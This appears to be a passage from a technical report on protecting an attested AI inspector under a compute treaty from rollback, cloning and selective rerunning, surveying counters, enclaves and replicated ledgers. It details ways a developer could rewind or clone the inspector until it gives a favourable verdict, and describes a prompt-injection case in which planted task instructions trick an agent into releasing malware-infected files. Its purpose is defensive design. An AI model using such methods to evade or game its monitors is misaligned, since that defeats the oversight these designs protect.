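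Keeping the proof zero-knowledge as well is harder. The usual way to show that a proof reveals nothing is to build a simulator that fakes a convincing conversation by rewinding the verifier. If a dishonest prover can rewind the verifier too, it can run the same simulator and get a false statement accepted. Barak and colleagues proved that this rules out simulators that treat the verifier as a black box, except for statements that are easy to decide without a proof. Their simulator instead uses the verifier's actual code. The resulting protocols cover all of NP, assuming secure hash functions, but hold only against provers with limited computing power. *Resolving the Simultaneous Resettability Conjecture and a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Strategy* (Deng, Goyal and Sahai, 2009) later gave the first construction that allows resets of both sides, and *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way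 Functions* (Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues) reduced the assumptions needed.

A verifier might also make new random choices after each reset, as an AI inspector does when it samples its words again. Cryptographers call rewinding such a verifier a *state restoration attack*. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner, 2016) introduced the attack, and *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks* (Holmgren, 2019) showed that resisting it is equivalent to a property called round-by-round soundness. Roughly, a false claim puts the prover in a losing position from the start, and each verifier message has at most a negligible chance of getting it out. If that chance is at most ε per message (one half in the ten-question interview), *T* attempts succeed with probability at most about *T*ε.

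### What carries over to a language model's questions

The inspector could use the same technique to choose its words. Before writing question *i*, it would compute a random seed

$$s_i=F_K\big(n\,\|\,H(x)\,\|\,c_i\big)$$

from the partner's challenge *n*, the hash of the logs and the conversation so far, *c*ᵢ. An identical answer would then always lead to the same follow-up question, provided that rounding in the hardware did not vary. The developer could no longer repeat an answer in the hope of a luckier response. The key would have to be the same after every restart and in every clone, since a new key would mean a new draw. It would also have to stay secret, or the developer could work out the inspector's random choices on a private copy of the model.

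But this does not stop the developer from changing the answer. "A hardware test" and "a test of the hardware" mean the same thing but lead to different seeds, so every paraphrase is another attempt. Extra attempts are harmless in the square protocol because each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding, but an attempt at an interview question is far more likely to succeed. Even if the staff could choose only among eight standard explanations, a developer with a 50% chance on each would have a 99.6% chance of finding one that worked.

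The proofs also rely on challenges that nobody can predict and answers that the verifier can check exactly. An experienced engineer could guess many of the inspector's questions without rewinding anything, and the inspector has to use judgement to decide whether "a failed experiment" is a good explanation. We can therefore conclude little from the proofs about an inspector that decides by how convincing the answers sound.

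Suppose the developer has falsified 5% of its log entries, and the inspector does a random spot check by requesting the original machine records behind some of the entries. False entries have no matching records. The inspector picks 400 entries using *F*, whose inputs include the hash of the logs, and requests all 400 records at once. The chance of missing every false entry is 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 800 million. If the developer rewinds and alters the logs slightly, it gets a new selection with the same odds, so a million attempts would give it about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once.

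If the inspector asked for the same 400 records one by one, a developer that could rewind would need only about 421 attempts. Whenever the inspector chose a false entry, the developer would rewind, change a trivial detail in its last message, and have the inspector choose again.

An inspector could still hold a conversation to understand the logs, then base its verdict on a large batch of random checks. The developer could rewind the conversation to steer the inspector's interpretation, but could not easily avoid the random checks. This approach works for recorded facts, such as when a job ran and on how many chips. It works less well for the job's purpose, which the inspector wanted to ask about.

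### Experiments with agent checkpoints

Many agent frameworks, the software that connects a language model to tools and files, already save checkpoints so that an agent can be rewound after an error. Two studies from 2026 examine what goes wrong when an agent resumes from a checkpoint. Neither study involves enclaves, but in both, a language model acts, loses its memory of what it did, and then acts again.

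In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover actions in all of them. In their main example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob under a random reference number. Bob controls a service that confirms receipts, and he makes it return a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again under a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a new payment.

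A test of this used the coding agent Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate action, compared with none of the ten without one. The test was small and covered only one model, and the simulated bank detected duplicates only by a number that the agent generated anew. The results are good evidence of how the failure happens, but not of how often it would occur elsewhere.

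They also restored an agent to a point just after a manager had approved one deletion, so it again held a single-use approval that it had already used. A server that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Both findings apply to the inspector. An outside witness that looked for repeated questions would have the bank's problem, because a rewound inspector may word its question differently. The witness should instead record the position of each message. If it receives two versions of question 7 from one interview, somebody has rewound the inspector, whatever the wording. Like the list of spent approvals, this record works because the restore doesn't affect it. (ACRFence itself is a proposal to log an agent's irreversible actions and have a second language model compare them with later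 ones. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built it.)

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, measured such failures on a larger scale. They took 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks and ran each in five frameworks, which gave 1,735 executions. In each, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five kinds of failure:

| What goes wrong after the restore | Share of executions |
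|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out something the agent relies on | 67.2% |
| Restored parts come from different moments | 28.2% |
| The outside world no longer matches the restored state | 11.4% |
| The agent takes a different path the second time | 67.7% |
| The agent has forgotten an action that took effect outside | 2.3% |

In one of their cases, an agent in the Hermes framework has to remove malware from a software project, scan the result and release it. Hermes saves a copy of the infected files just before the agent edits them. The agent cleans the files, and the scan passes. Instructions that the attacker has added to the task then cause a harmless-looking error and recommend going back to the saved copy. Hermes restores the infected files, but the agent still has the genuine passing result for the cleaned files in its conversation, so it releases the infected ones.

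An attested inspector has some protection against this because the signed report ties the verdict to a hash of the logs. But if the inspector reads the logs on Monday and hashes the files on disk on Tuesday, the developer can swap the files in between and get the same mismatch. The code should therefore hash the data as the inspector reads it.

The failure that matters most for the inspector is taking a different path after being restored. Wu and colleagues warn of "retry amplification", in which someone keeps restoring a checkpoint until a random decision comes out favourably, which amounts to rewinding the inspector. They re-executed the later steps three times and counted any difference that could affect the task's outcome, so their 67.7% figure is not the rate at which a verdict would flip.

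E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine with its files and memory, is the closest match to an enclave in the study. It never left out or mixed up internal state, but its agents still took a different path in 175 of 347 executions. A complete snapshot therefore prevents the scan problem but not the retry problem. Vague instructions made divergence more likely, especially when they didn't specify the order of steps or what counted as success, so a precise inspection plan should reduce what the developer can gain from another attempt.

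Wu and colleagues study a weaker attacker than the one under the treaty. They assume that the checkpoint system is honest and that the attacker can only influence inputs and cause errors. Under the treaty, the attacker is the developer, who controls the machine and can restore the inspector to an earlier state at any time.

In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an agent in an enclave. They restored an old memory file that authorized an outside reviewer whose permission the user had since withdrawn, then asked the agent to send a confidential file to the currently authorized reviewer. An unprotected agent sent it to the wrong reviewer in all ten trials. Five existing defences each failed in seven to ten of ten trials, partly because signatures and fingerprints stored beside the memory were rolled back with it. The attack never worked when the agent ran in an Intel TDX machine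 and compared its memory with a ledger kept on other machines.

However, this ledger gains an entry only when the agent finishes handling a request. An aborted cycle, in the paper's words, "contributes no entry". If the whole interview were one request, the developer could see a hard follow-up question, crash the inspector and try another answer, and the ledger would have no record of it. The inspector would have to record each answer in the ledger before releasing its next question, so that the developer commits to the answer before seeing the reaction. In Jin and colleagues' tests, communicating with the ledger took about 60 milliseconds per coding task, so even ten times that would hardly be noticeable in a two-hour interview.

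## Monotonic counters

An inspector can recognize an old sealed file by checking it against a monotonic counter, a protected number that can only go up and that survives a power cut.

### Comparing the file with the counter

In the treaty example, the counter would work like this:

1. In March the counter stands at 7. The inspector seals its total of 60 units together with the number 7.
2. In April it reads a log of 35 units, raises the counter to 8, and seals the new total of 95 with the number 8.
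3. The developer restarts the inspector and supplies March's file.
4. The inspector finds a 7 in the file and an 8 on the counter, and refuses to continue.

The developer cannot edit the number in the file without the sealing key. But it carries the messages between the enclave and the counter, so it could record the answer "7" in March and replay it in April. The inspector therefore has to send the counter a new random number with each request and check that the signed answer includes it, just as the partner does with the inspector.

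### A power cut between two writes

Step 2 involves two writes, one to the counter and one to the disk, and the power can fail between them.

If the inspector raises the counter before the new file is saved, a power cut between the two steps leaves the counter at 8 and the newest file at 7. The inspector will always refuse that file, so an honest developer loses its running total by accident.

If the inspector saves the file first, the same power cut leaves the counter at 7. March's file still matches, so the inspector can start again from there. But a dishonest developer can cut the power deliberately. It submits a log, looks at the verdict, cuts the power before the counter rises, and tries a different log from the same starting total.

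One possible fix is to withhold the verdict until the new state is final. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) considers a design in which the protected program first hands over its new state and its answer in encrypted form. Once the host has stored both, the program records their hash in protected memory and decrypts the answer. The paper rejects this design partly because the host can see how long the program took and how large the encrypted output is, and discard the run if it dislikes what it sees. An inspector that writes a longer explanation when it finds a violation would reveal the violation through the size of its output.

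The protected record therefore has to change before the job begins, which makes an accident far more likely to lock the inspector out. Suppose the inspector runs one two-hour job a month. If it raises the counter just before saving, and the save takes 43 milliseconds (the time for a disk write in the *Memoir* tests), it is vulnerable to a power cut for only half a second a year. If it raises the counter before each job, it is vulnerable for 24 hours a year.

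### Replaying the interrupted job

Memoir gets around this by storing a hash of the program's whole history in place of a number. Each new request *r* changes the hash:

$$h_n = H\big(h_{n-1}\,\|\,r_n\big)$$

In the treaty example, a request would consist of the logs and the partner's challenge. April's job then proceeds as follows:

1. The developer's software saves March's sealed file and April's request to disk.
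2. The inspector checks that March's file contains the current hash, *h*₇.
3. It replaces *h*₇ in protected memory with *h*₈, which depends on April's request.
4. It reads the logs, seals its new state with *h*₈ and returns the verdict.

If the power fails after step 3, the developer presents March's file and April's request again. The inspector hashes the two together, gets *h*₈, concludes that this is the interrupted job, and runs it again. A different log would produce a different hash, so the developer can't use a crash, real or staged, to try another log. A plain counter could not distinguish the two logs, because either would take it from 7 to 8.

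Repeating a job is harmless only if it always gives the same result. Memoir therefore requires a deterministic program, which takes its random numbers from a generator with a sealed seed and receives the time as an input. Determinism is harder to achieve for an AI inspector, since some models change their verdicts on identical input even at temperature 0. If rounding differences occasionally flip the verdict, every staged crash gives the developer another chance at a favorable one. The inspector can detect a replay, because the file's hash is one step behind, and could report it, but it could not determine how many replays had come before.

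Parno and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof, 5,816 steps long, that their design is safe. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot mount sophisticated hardware attacks, but a developer with its own data centre might mount them. Their prototype ran on a single processor core, with the others switched off. On an ordinary server, where several cores run at once, two clones might both read *h*₇ from the protected memory before either replaced it, and each could then return a verdict on a different log.

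*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) sets similar requirements. Once a program has accepted an input, it must continue with that input or not advance at all, and a loss of power must never leave it permanently stuck. Each update flips only one bit of protected memory, the fewest possible, because the scheme counts in a *Gray code*, where consecutive numbers differ by one bit. Going from 7 to 8 changes four bits in ordinary binary (0111 to 1000) but only one in a Gray code (0100 to 1100). Flipping a single bit reduces wear on the memory, and a power cut during the update should leave either the old number or the new one.

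### Giving each verdict a number

A counter can also number the verdicts, which makes selective rerunning harder to hide. The idea comes from research on groups of computers that must agree even though some may send false messages. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed giving each computer a small trusted log to prevent *equivocation*, in which a faulty machine sends conflicting messages to different members of the group. Without any trusted component, such a group cannot tolerate more than a third of its members being faulty.

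TrInc, a design from 2009, does this with a counter. Parno and colleagues, who rebuilt it as one of Memoir's test programs, describe how it works. A program submits the hash of a message and asks TrInc to raise the counter. TrInc returns a signed certificate:

$$\text{certificate} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(\text{counter ID},\; n-1,\; n,\; H(\text{message})\big)$$

The counter goes from *n* − 1 to *n* only once, so two different messages cannot both have number *n*.

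For the treaty, the message would be the inspector's report, and the partner would accept only verdicts with a certificate from one agreed counter. Suppose the last verdict the partner received had number 40. The developer now runs ten clones on one challenge, and the seventh to finish returns "kept". Its certificate has number 47, so the partner can see that numbers 41 to 46 are missing. To find out about 48 to 50, the partner has to ask for the counter's current value, using a new random number so that the developer can't send an old answer.

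If the inspector takes its number only after reaching a verdict, the developer can watch for signs of a bad verdict and stop the run before it uses a number. It is safer for the inspector to take one number before it opens the logs, tied to their hash and the challenge, and another for the verdict, so that even an abandoned run leaves a gap. An inspector that questions the developer's staff would also need a number for each question, or the developer could rewind the interview between the first number and the last.

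A gap in the counter values shows that something is missing, but not what the missing verdict was, and an accidental crash leaves the same gap as a hidden run.

### Speed and wear

Many computers have a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a separate security chip with counters and a little protected memory. Parno and colleagues tested TPMs from three manufacturers:

| Operation | Time | Limit |
|---|---|---|
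| Raise a counter | 30 to 68 ms | One per 3.55 seconds (Infineon) or 4.12 seconds (Atmel) |
| Read protected memory | 10 to 15 ms | None reported |
| Write protected memory | 34 to 82 ms | About 100,000 writes in the chip's lifetime |

The TPM specification of the time required only one counter increase every five seconds. The third chip, from STMicro, seemed to have no speed limit, contrary to the specification. That is a weakness, because a host could increase the counter to its maximum, where it might start over or stop working.

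A program that writes once a second would wear out the protected memory in less than 28 hours. Parno and colleagues therefore built a second version of Memoir that keeps the running hash in a register that the chip clears at each reboot, and copies the hash to permanent memory only before a shutdown. They estimated that, with two permanent writes per boot, the memory would last more than 136 years. But this version needs a backup battery to copy the hash when the power fails. Without one, a power cut erases the hash before it is copied, and the program will not run.

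The treaty's inspector could use the simpler version. Even at a thousand writes a year, the chip would take a century to wear out. Memoir's protection against rollback added only 76 milliseconds to each request. The chips in these tests date from 2011 or earlier, but there is no obvious reason newer ones would be too slow for a monthly job.

### Counters in Intel's enclaves

Intel once supplied counters for SGX enclaves. Cen and Zhang explain in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* that these counters relied on the management engine and were not part of SGX itself. The management engine is a small computer in the chipset with its own firmware, a battery-backed clock and replay-resistant storage. An Intel enclave used that storage to protect a database of counters, and other enclaves could call it to create, increment, read or delete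 a counter.

Intel then withdrew the service from Linux, which most data centres use. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, a support article last reviewed in August 2021, states that the removal took effect in version 2.9 of the Linux development kit and covers every Linux platform, including personal computers. The counters remained available on Windows 10. The article notes that some Linux users turn to a TPM instead.

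A TPM can replace the lost counters, but the enclave has to reach it through ordinary software that the host controls. The developer could connect the inspector to a different TPM with a lower count, much as it could pass a challenge to another machine, so the inspector needs to know the key of the chip it started with. Some servers also offer a virtual TPM, which is a program. A developer who runs that program outside an enclave can restore an old copy of the TPM along with the old file.

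The newer confidential virtual machines do not fill this gap. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) write in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* that commercial enclaves rarely offer counters. Intel's TDX includes a trusted timer, but a timer cannot show which of two files is the latest. TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro protect a machine while it runs but do not protect its long-term storage. A counter that survives a restart has to come from a TPM or from a service on other machines.

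### Losing or moving the counter

The developer can't lower a counter but may be able to destroy it. In Intel's old service, if the special enclave detected that its database was corrupt or had lost its link to the management engine, it started a new database, and all existing counters were lost. Cen and Zhang tell programmers to detect such a loss and handle it properly.

The inspector should stop if its counter no longer exists. If it instead created a new counter and accepted whatever file the developer supplied, the developer could damage the database on purpose and present March's file. Each of Intel's counters had a unique identifier, so the inspector could prevent this by sealing the identifier together with its total and refusing any file whose counter is gone.

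That check doesn't help if the developer supplies no file. An inspector with no saved state creates a new counter and starts from a total of zero, as it did on the first day of the treaty. Only the partner can catch this, by recording the counter's identifier at the beginning and requiring the same identifier in every report.

Moving the inspector to another machine causes a similar difficulty, because the counter is part of the old hardware. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) includes counters in the state that has to move with a program, and its system tries to prevent extra copies of that program. Copying only the counter's value isn't enough, because the old machine still has a file and a counter that match. If the total is 95 with the counter at 8, and the new machine also starts at 8, the developer has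 two working inspectors, each of which can read a different log.

The move therefore has to permanently disable the old inspector. Memoir's procedure for software upgrades would also work here. In a single step, the old program enters a final state in which it refuses all further requests, and releases its data encrypted so that only its successor can read it. If a crash interrupts this step, the host can replay it, but only with the same successor.

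### Checking the counter at the wrong moment

Even a sound counter fails if the program uses it incorrectly. *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a tool called Tamarin to look for such mistakes. A researcher describes the program as a set of rules for moving from one state to another, and writes a property in logic that should always hold. Tamarin then searches for a sequence of steps that breaks the property. The search may find an attack, prove that none exists in the model, or never finish.

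They applied it to three open-source SGX programs. One was Hyperledger Sawtooth, blockchain software that uses a lottery to decide which computer adds the next block. Each computer's enclave draws a random waiting time, and the shortest wait wins. When the wait is over, the enclave issues a certificate. To make sure that each wait produced only one, the program did the following:

1. read the counter and check that it still had the value recorded at the start of the wait;
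2. issue the certificate;
3. raise the counter.

Analysis with Tamarin showed that two enclaves on one machine could both complete step 1 before either reached step 3, and then both issue a certificate. Sawtooth's developers fixed this by incrementing the counter at the start instead of reading it. Each increment returns a different value, so only one enclave can get the value it expects.

The inspector should do the same when it loads its total, and it should use the number that the increase returns. In the attack on BI-SGX described earlier, two clones each raised the counter and then both read 9. If the increase had returned the number, one clone would have received 8 and the other 9. An inspector with a file numbered 7 would continue if it received 8 and stop if it received 9.

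The developer could still start a second clone to advance the counter and make the first clone's next file out of date. That would stop the inspector but would not produce a false verdict. A better device would compare and replace in one operation, changing *h*₇ to *h*₈ only if it still held *h*₇. The second clone would then fail without harming the first, and Memoir's crash recovery would still work.

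The program SGXEnabledAccess had the same flaw inside a single enclave. It lets patients control a health provider's access to their data by sending numbered signals, and it accepts a signal only if its number is higher than the last. But two threads could both check an old signal before either recorded its number, so an attacker could extend the provider's access by replaying a signal that had granted it. Jangid and colleagues fixed this with a lock that lets only one thread at a time check and update the number.

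The third program was BI-SGX itself. Jangid and colleagues proposed numbering its items with a counter, a repair that Briongos and colleagues later defeated with clones. Tamarin had proved that the repaired version had the intended property, which was that requests with different numbers get different data. The proof was correct, but the property did not forbid sealing two different items under the same number, as the clones did.

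An inspector's designers could easily make the same kind of omission. Proving that no two verdicts have the same number does not prove that no two verdicts start from the same total, or vice versa.

Tamarin found all three attacks in under 80 seconds. Proving the repaired versions took less than a minute for two of them and about two hours for SGXEnabledAccess. The slow part is translating the program into rules, which someone has to do by hand, and a mistake in the translation can hide a flaw in the code. The Tamarin models were also small, at 250 to 450 lines each. The method could feasibly check the part of the inspector that loads and saves its state, but it can't check whether a language model judges the logs correctly.

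### Counters with a limit on copies

Keyfort, built by Wilde and colleagues, combines counters with a direct defence against clones. It works on RISC-V, an open processor design. A small piece of trusted firmware called the security monitor starts each enclave and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Because the monitor starts every enclave, it can count them.

Keyfort adds three checks:

- The monitor remembers the latest version of each program and refuses to start any other, so the host cannot bring back an old version with a known flaw.
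- Each program has a limit *N* on the number of copies that may run at once. The default is 1, and the monitor refuses to start any more.
- A program can create counters and seal their values with its state. The counters belong to the program and not to one version of it, so they survive an update.

The attestation report includes the program's identity, its version and *N*. The treaty partner could see from this that the machine allowed only one inspector at a time.

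The counters and checks took about 160 lines of code. On a small four-core board, saving or loading a 16-byte state took 0.9% to 1.6% longer when a counter value was included. For a one-megabyte state, the increase was less than 0.01%.

Keyfort can also move a program to another machine. The old copy stops accepting input as soon as it exports its state, and the new copy starts work only after the old monitor has destroyed the old copy. If a message is lost at the critical point, the program may end up running on neither machine, and the operator gets an alarm. Wilde and colleagues chose this over a version that would recover automatically but might briefly leave both copies active. Moving a state of up to 16 kilobytes, enough for a running total and some notes, took about a second and a half.

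Wilde and colleagues designed Keyfort for cars and household devices, whose owners may want to get around a subscription or a speed limit. The owner has physical control of the device, as the developer does under the treaty, but they assume that the hardware and the monitor withstand attack. Keyfort's counters are also only software, so if the monitor keeps them in ordinary storage, the host can roll them back along with the monitor. They need underlying storage that resists replay, which many vehicles have in their flash memory chips.

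The limit on copies applies only to copies that run at the same time. The developer can still run the inspector ten times in a row, and the partner will notice only if each run takes a number from the counter. Each monitor also counts only the enclaves on its own machine, so a developer with ten machines can run ten inspectors, each with *N* = 1 in its report and its own counter in order.

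## Sharing the record of the latest state among several machines

A counter on the developer's own machine covers only that machine, and the developer has physical access to it. Other machines can instead store the latest version number of the inspector's sealed file. The file stays on the developer's disk, and the inspector retrieves that number from them whenever it restarts. To pass off March's file as current, the developer would also have to erase the record of April's version from those machines.

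This suits a treaty because the shared record is only a number or a 32-byte hash, which the parties can send across a border even when they cannot send the logs.

### A counter held by a group

Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, had a group of machines with SGX enclaves keep counters for one another. Each machine runs a helper enclave. When the inspector wants to save April's total, it goes through five steps:

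1. The inspector asks the helper on its own machine to raise its counter from 7 to 8.
2. The helper signs the new value and sends it to the helpers on the other machines.
3. Each of them writes the value in a table and sends back an echo.
4. When the first helper has enough echoes, it returns each one to its sender. The sender checks that the echo is still valid and replies with a final acknowledgement.
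5. Once enough acknowledgements have arrived, the inspector seals the total of 95 with the number 8.

The group stores one counter per helper, and each helper keeps a table of the counters for programs on its own machine. The second round of messages detects a helper that restarted after sending its echo and lost the counter value. If the developer later supplies the March file, the inspector finds that the counter is 7 in the file but 8 in the helper's table. A helper that has itself restarted asks the others for its latest value and compares it with its own sealed table.

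Suppose an attacker has compromised *f* of the *n* machines and *u* machines may fail to answer. ROTE requires

$$n=f+2u+1$$

and waits for *f* + *u* + 1 replies, a number known as the *quorum*. Any two quorums then have at least 2(*f* + *u* + 1) − *n* = *f* + 1 machines in common. At least one of those is honest, so every later reading includes a machine that stored the latest number. A group that has to withstand one compromised machine and one silent one needs four machines and three replies. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2023) points out that compromised machines can also stay silent, so *u* should be at least *f*, and the group then needs 3*f* + 1 machines.

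An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, compared with 80 to 250 milliseconds for Intel's old SGX counters. When the machines were at distant sites, an update took hundreds of milliseconds, which still hardly matters for a two-hour job.

Matetic and colleagues say an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. This assumes the attacker has compromised no more than *f* of the machines. The guarantee is strong if the machines belong to many independent companies, but much weaker if they are all in the developer's data centre, where one operator can reset the whole group.

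### When a helper restarts at the wrong moment

A group also has to let its members recover after a crash, and this is easy to get wrong. The natural method is for a restarted machine to ask the others for the latest number and adopt the highest answer. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, show how this fails even if every enclave follows its code. In the treaty example, suppose that machines A, B and C all hold the number 7, and that storing or reading a number takes two replies:

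1. The inspector sends out the number 8. C receives it first, stores it and acknowledges it.
2. C crashes and loses its memory. It asks A and B, which have not yet received the 8, and goes back to 7.
3. B now receives the 8 and acknowledges it. The inspector has two acknowledgements and continues.
4. The developer restarts the inspector with March's file. The inspector asks A and C, and both answer 7.

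A developer that controls C's power supply and the network could arrange this deliberately. Keshavarzi and colleagues found errors of this kind in published designs. ROTE avoids these errors with its second round, but Keshavarzi and colleagues note that it may get stuck, because all the machines that answered the first round must be available again for the second.

Their own algorithm, TEE-Rex, numbers each machine's restarts. When C recovers, it sends its new restart number to B, which includes it in its later acknowledgement to the inspector. The inspector then detects that C's acknowledgement dates from before the restart, discards it and asks C again. Earlier designs kept the restart numbers in hardware counters, but TEE-Rex stores them on the other machines.

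TEE-Rex needs *d* + *c* + 1 machines, where *d* is the number that never recover and *c* is the number that crash at least once, including those *d*. Five machines can therefore tolerate three machines crashing, one of them permanently. Any number of machines may lose their state over time if the crashes are far enough apart. If the developer restarts the entire group at once, no machine has a copy that the others can rely on, and the group stops answering rather than returning an old number.

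Keshavarzi and colleagues also worked out how many machines are necessary if the limits on failures hold throughout. Let *k* be the greatest number of faulty machines, *r* the number of those that an attacker may roll back, and *b* the number of healthy machines that restart at least once. Reliable storage is possible if and only if

$$n\ge 2k+\min(b,r)+1$$

When *r* is no larger than *b*, this is the number of machines the group would need if those *r* machines could send arbitrary false messages. Saving state to disk can reduce the number of machines needed. With *k* = 1, *r* = 1 and *b* = 2, four machines are enough if all four save their state to disk, and five are enough without disks.

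All of this assumes that the enclaves run their code correctly. A developer that can tamper with the memory of its own machines may break that assumption, so machines on its premises should be counted in ROTE's *f*.

### Letting the partner keep the record

The users of a service can also keep the record themselves. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, call their version of this LCM. Each client stores the number and hash from its last request and sends both with the next one. The enclave compares them with its own list. If the host has restored an older file, the list is out of date, the values differ, and the enclave halts. Otherwise the enclave carries out request *o* from client *i*, gives it the next number *t*, and extends the hash:

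$$h_t=H\big(h_{t-1}\,\|\,o\,\|\,t\,\|\,i\big)$$

A host can still run two clones and connect some clients to each. Neither group notices at first, because each clone's history is consistent. But the host cannot rejoin the groups without a client detecting the fork. Each reply also gives the number of the latest request that a majority of clients have seen. If the host splits ten clients into two groups of five, that number stops advancing for all of them, which is a warning sign.

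Brandenburger and colleagues tested this on a database in an SGX enclave, and the database kept 72% to 98% of its speed. They assume that the clients trust one another and that an administrator creates the keys.

In the treaty, the partner would be a client, but the developer should not be. Suppose the partner's last request was number 7, in March, and the developer itself submits April's log as request 8. If the developer then restores the file from March, the partner's next request still matches that file, because it refers to request 7. The partner can only detect a rollback to a point before its own last contact, so it has to take part in every update by exchanging a short message for each monthly job.

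LCM also does little against selective rerunning. The hash covers the request but not the result, so if the developer gives the partner's request to two clones and they reach different verdicts, both produce the same new hash. The developer can then deliver the reply it prefers and delete the other clone. Encrypting the reply so that only the partner can read it would make this choice harder, but the developer would probably insist on reading it to check that it discloses only one bit.

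### A small ledger that the host cannot rewind

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that a cloud provider could run for customers who do not trust the provider. One example is the messaging service Signal, which limits how many times someone can guess the PIN protecting a user's backup. A provider that could roll back the count of guesses could try every PIN, much as the developer could repeat its yearly appeal.

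Nimble keeps an append-only ledger for each application. Ordinary cloud storage holds the entries, and several small enclaves called *endorsers* each hold the ledger's latest position and hash in memory. To read the ledger, the inspector sends a random number. A majority of the endorsers must sign that number together with the latest position and hash, so the provider cannot substitute an old answer. To save a new state, the inspector signs it together with its intended position, then appends the signed state there.

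This also handles the fork in which two clones start from a total of 60. Both read position 7, reach 90, and try to write position 8, but only one can succeed. If the inspector returns a verdict only after it has a valid receipt from the endorsers, the clone whose write fails returns nothing.

An application can keep a large state in separate storage and put only its hash in the ledger. If it crashes between the two writes, the stored state is one position ahead of the ledger, and the application appends the missing hash after it restarts. As with a local counter, if an inspector makes its ledger entry only after reading the logs, the developer can crash it before it makes the entry.

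The endorsers are simple because they only guarantee that nobody receives an old state. Software outside the enclaves has to keep the service available. Angel and colleagues reason that a dishonest provider can always refuse service, so protecting availability inside the enclaves would gain the customer little. They verified the core protocol with Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct. The service handled tens of thousands of requests a second with a delay under 3.2 milliseconds when it kept its data in memory, and several thousand with a delay of 30 milliseconds when it used Microsoft's Azure Table storage.

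Unlike ROTE, Nimble also has a procedure for replacing endorsers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) calls such a procedure critical for production systems. Machines will fail over the life of a treaty, so the inspector would also need a way to replace them.

Angel and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope, arguing that customers of confidential cloud services already accept that risk. The treaty partner has less reason to accept it, because a developer that runs all the endorsers might restore their memory by physical means.

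### Protecting a whole disk

An application has to be rewritten to use Nimble, and adapting one file system took three person-months. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by intercepting every disk write below the file system. It encrypts the data and copies it to backups that also run in confidential virtual machines. Every machine's protected memory holds the hashes used to detect old data. After a restart, the machine fetches the hashes from a backup, checks its entire disk and replaces anything out of date.

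A group needs at least *f* + 1 machines to recover from *f* failures, so two are enough for one failure. If an attacker rolls back every machine in the group, the software still detects the rollback but cannot recover the data, so the service stops instead of continuing with outdated data.

Rollbaccine slowed most tests by at most 19%, but a simulated mail server, which constantly forces data to disk, lost 71% of its throughput. On write-heavy tasks, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble, but only when Nimble recorded every write separately. Nimble's designers had recorded writes in batches of 100, which is faster but lets an attacker undo the latest batch.

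Programs usually let the operating system delay a write, and Rollbaccine preserves this behaviour. If the inspector released its verdict before forcing the new total to disk, the developer could crash the machine in between and the total would be lost. Chu and colleagues do not count this as a rollback, since nobody changed the disk. The inspector's code would therefore have to finish writing the total to disk before releasing the verdict.

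A backup in the partner's country has another drawback for the treaty, because it would hold an encrypted copy of the inspector's disk, possibly including the logs that the developer refused to send abroad. Sharing only a counter or a hash avoids this.

*CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, October 2026) presents a storage system for confidential virtual machines that relies on an outside counter service for freshness. The system groups writes into *epochs* and registers each epoch with the service. A crash can lose at most one epoch in the stricter mode and two in the faster one. With a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds to the service, registering every operation added 7% to 10% to the running time. Epochs of about a quarter of a second reduced this to around 2.5% for two of the three types of storage.

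In this design, a restarted machine counts as a new one. It generates a new key at each boot, and a trusted party has to check its attestation report and supply the disk key again. The counter service rejects clones and old copies of the disk.

Sommer and colleagues assume that the counter service and this trusted party are honest. In their setting the trusted party is the customer, who owns the data. Neither side of the treaty fits that role, because the developer could register an old epoch as the current one, and the partner would hold the key to the inspector's disk. The treaty would have to split the role, for example by letting the partner run the counter while enclaves generate and pass on the disk key.

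Another option is to detect rollbacks after they happen. *HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) does this by checking for violations of causality. Suppose worker A reaches step 8 and sends the result to worker B, and the host then returns A to step 7. B's records now contain an effect whose cause is missing from A's history. Workers log these dependencies, and a separate auditing service checks them. Logging added 8% to 35% overhead on AMD's confidential virtual machines, and the application could still scale in proportion to the number of machines.

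This suits a large cluster whose workers exchange messages constantly. But the treaty's inspector may communicate with the outside only a few times in each job, and if it were rolled back between two messages, an auditor would find no missing cause. Detecting the rollback afterwards would also be too late if the partner had already acted on the verdict.

### A blockchain as the shared record

The two sides could use a public blockchain instead of building their own group of machines. The inspector would post a hash of its state after every job, and after a restart it would accept only the file whose hash matches its latest entry.

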